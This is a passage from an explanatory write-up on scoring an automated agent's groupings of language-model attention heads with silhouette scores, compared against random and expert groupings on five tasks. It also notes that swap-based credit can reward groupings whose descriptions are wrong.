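where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head would fit better elsewhere. The table gives the average scores on the five tasks that the researchers tested this way.

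| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Naming the recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Remembering objects' colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking what is in a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent always beat random grouping but usually fell well short of the experts. On four of the five tasks, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, but for Pythia the two were almost unrelated. The scores varied a lot between runs, so one practical use of them is to run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping.

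An agent can get a high score even when its descriptions are wrong. Suppose it correctly groups two heads that both copy people's names, but describes them as copying the last noun in the sentence. Swapping the heads would leave the output unchanged, so the agent would get full credit for the group. To catch the mistake, someone would need to test the heads on a sentence whose last noun isn't a name.
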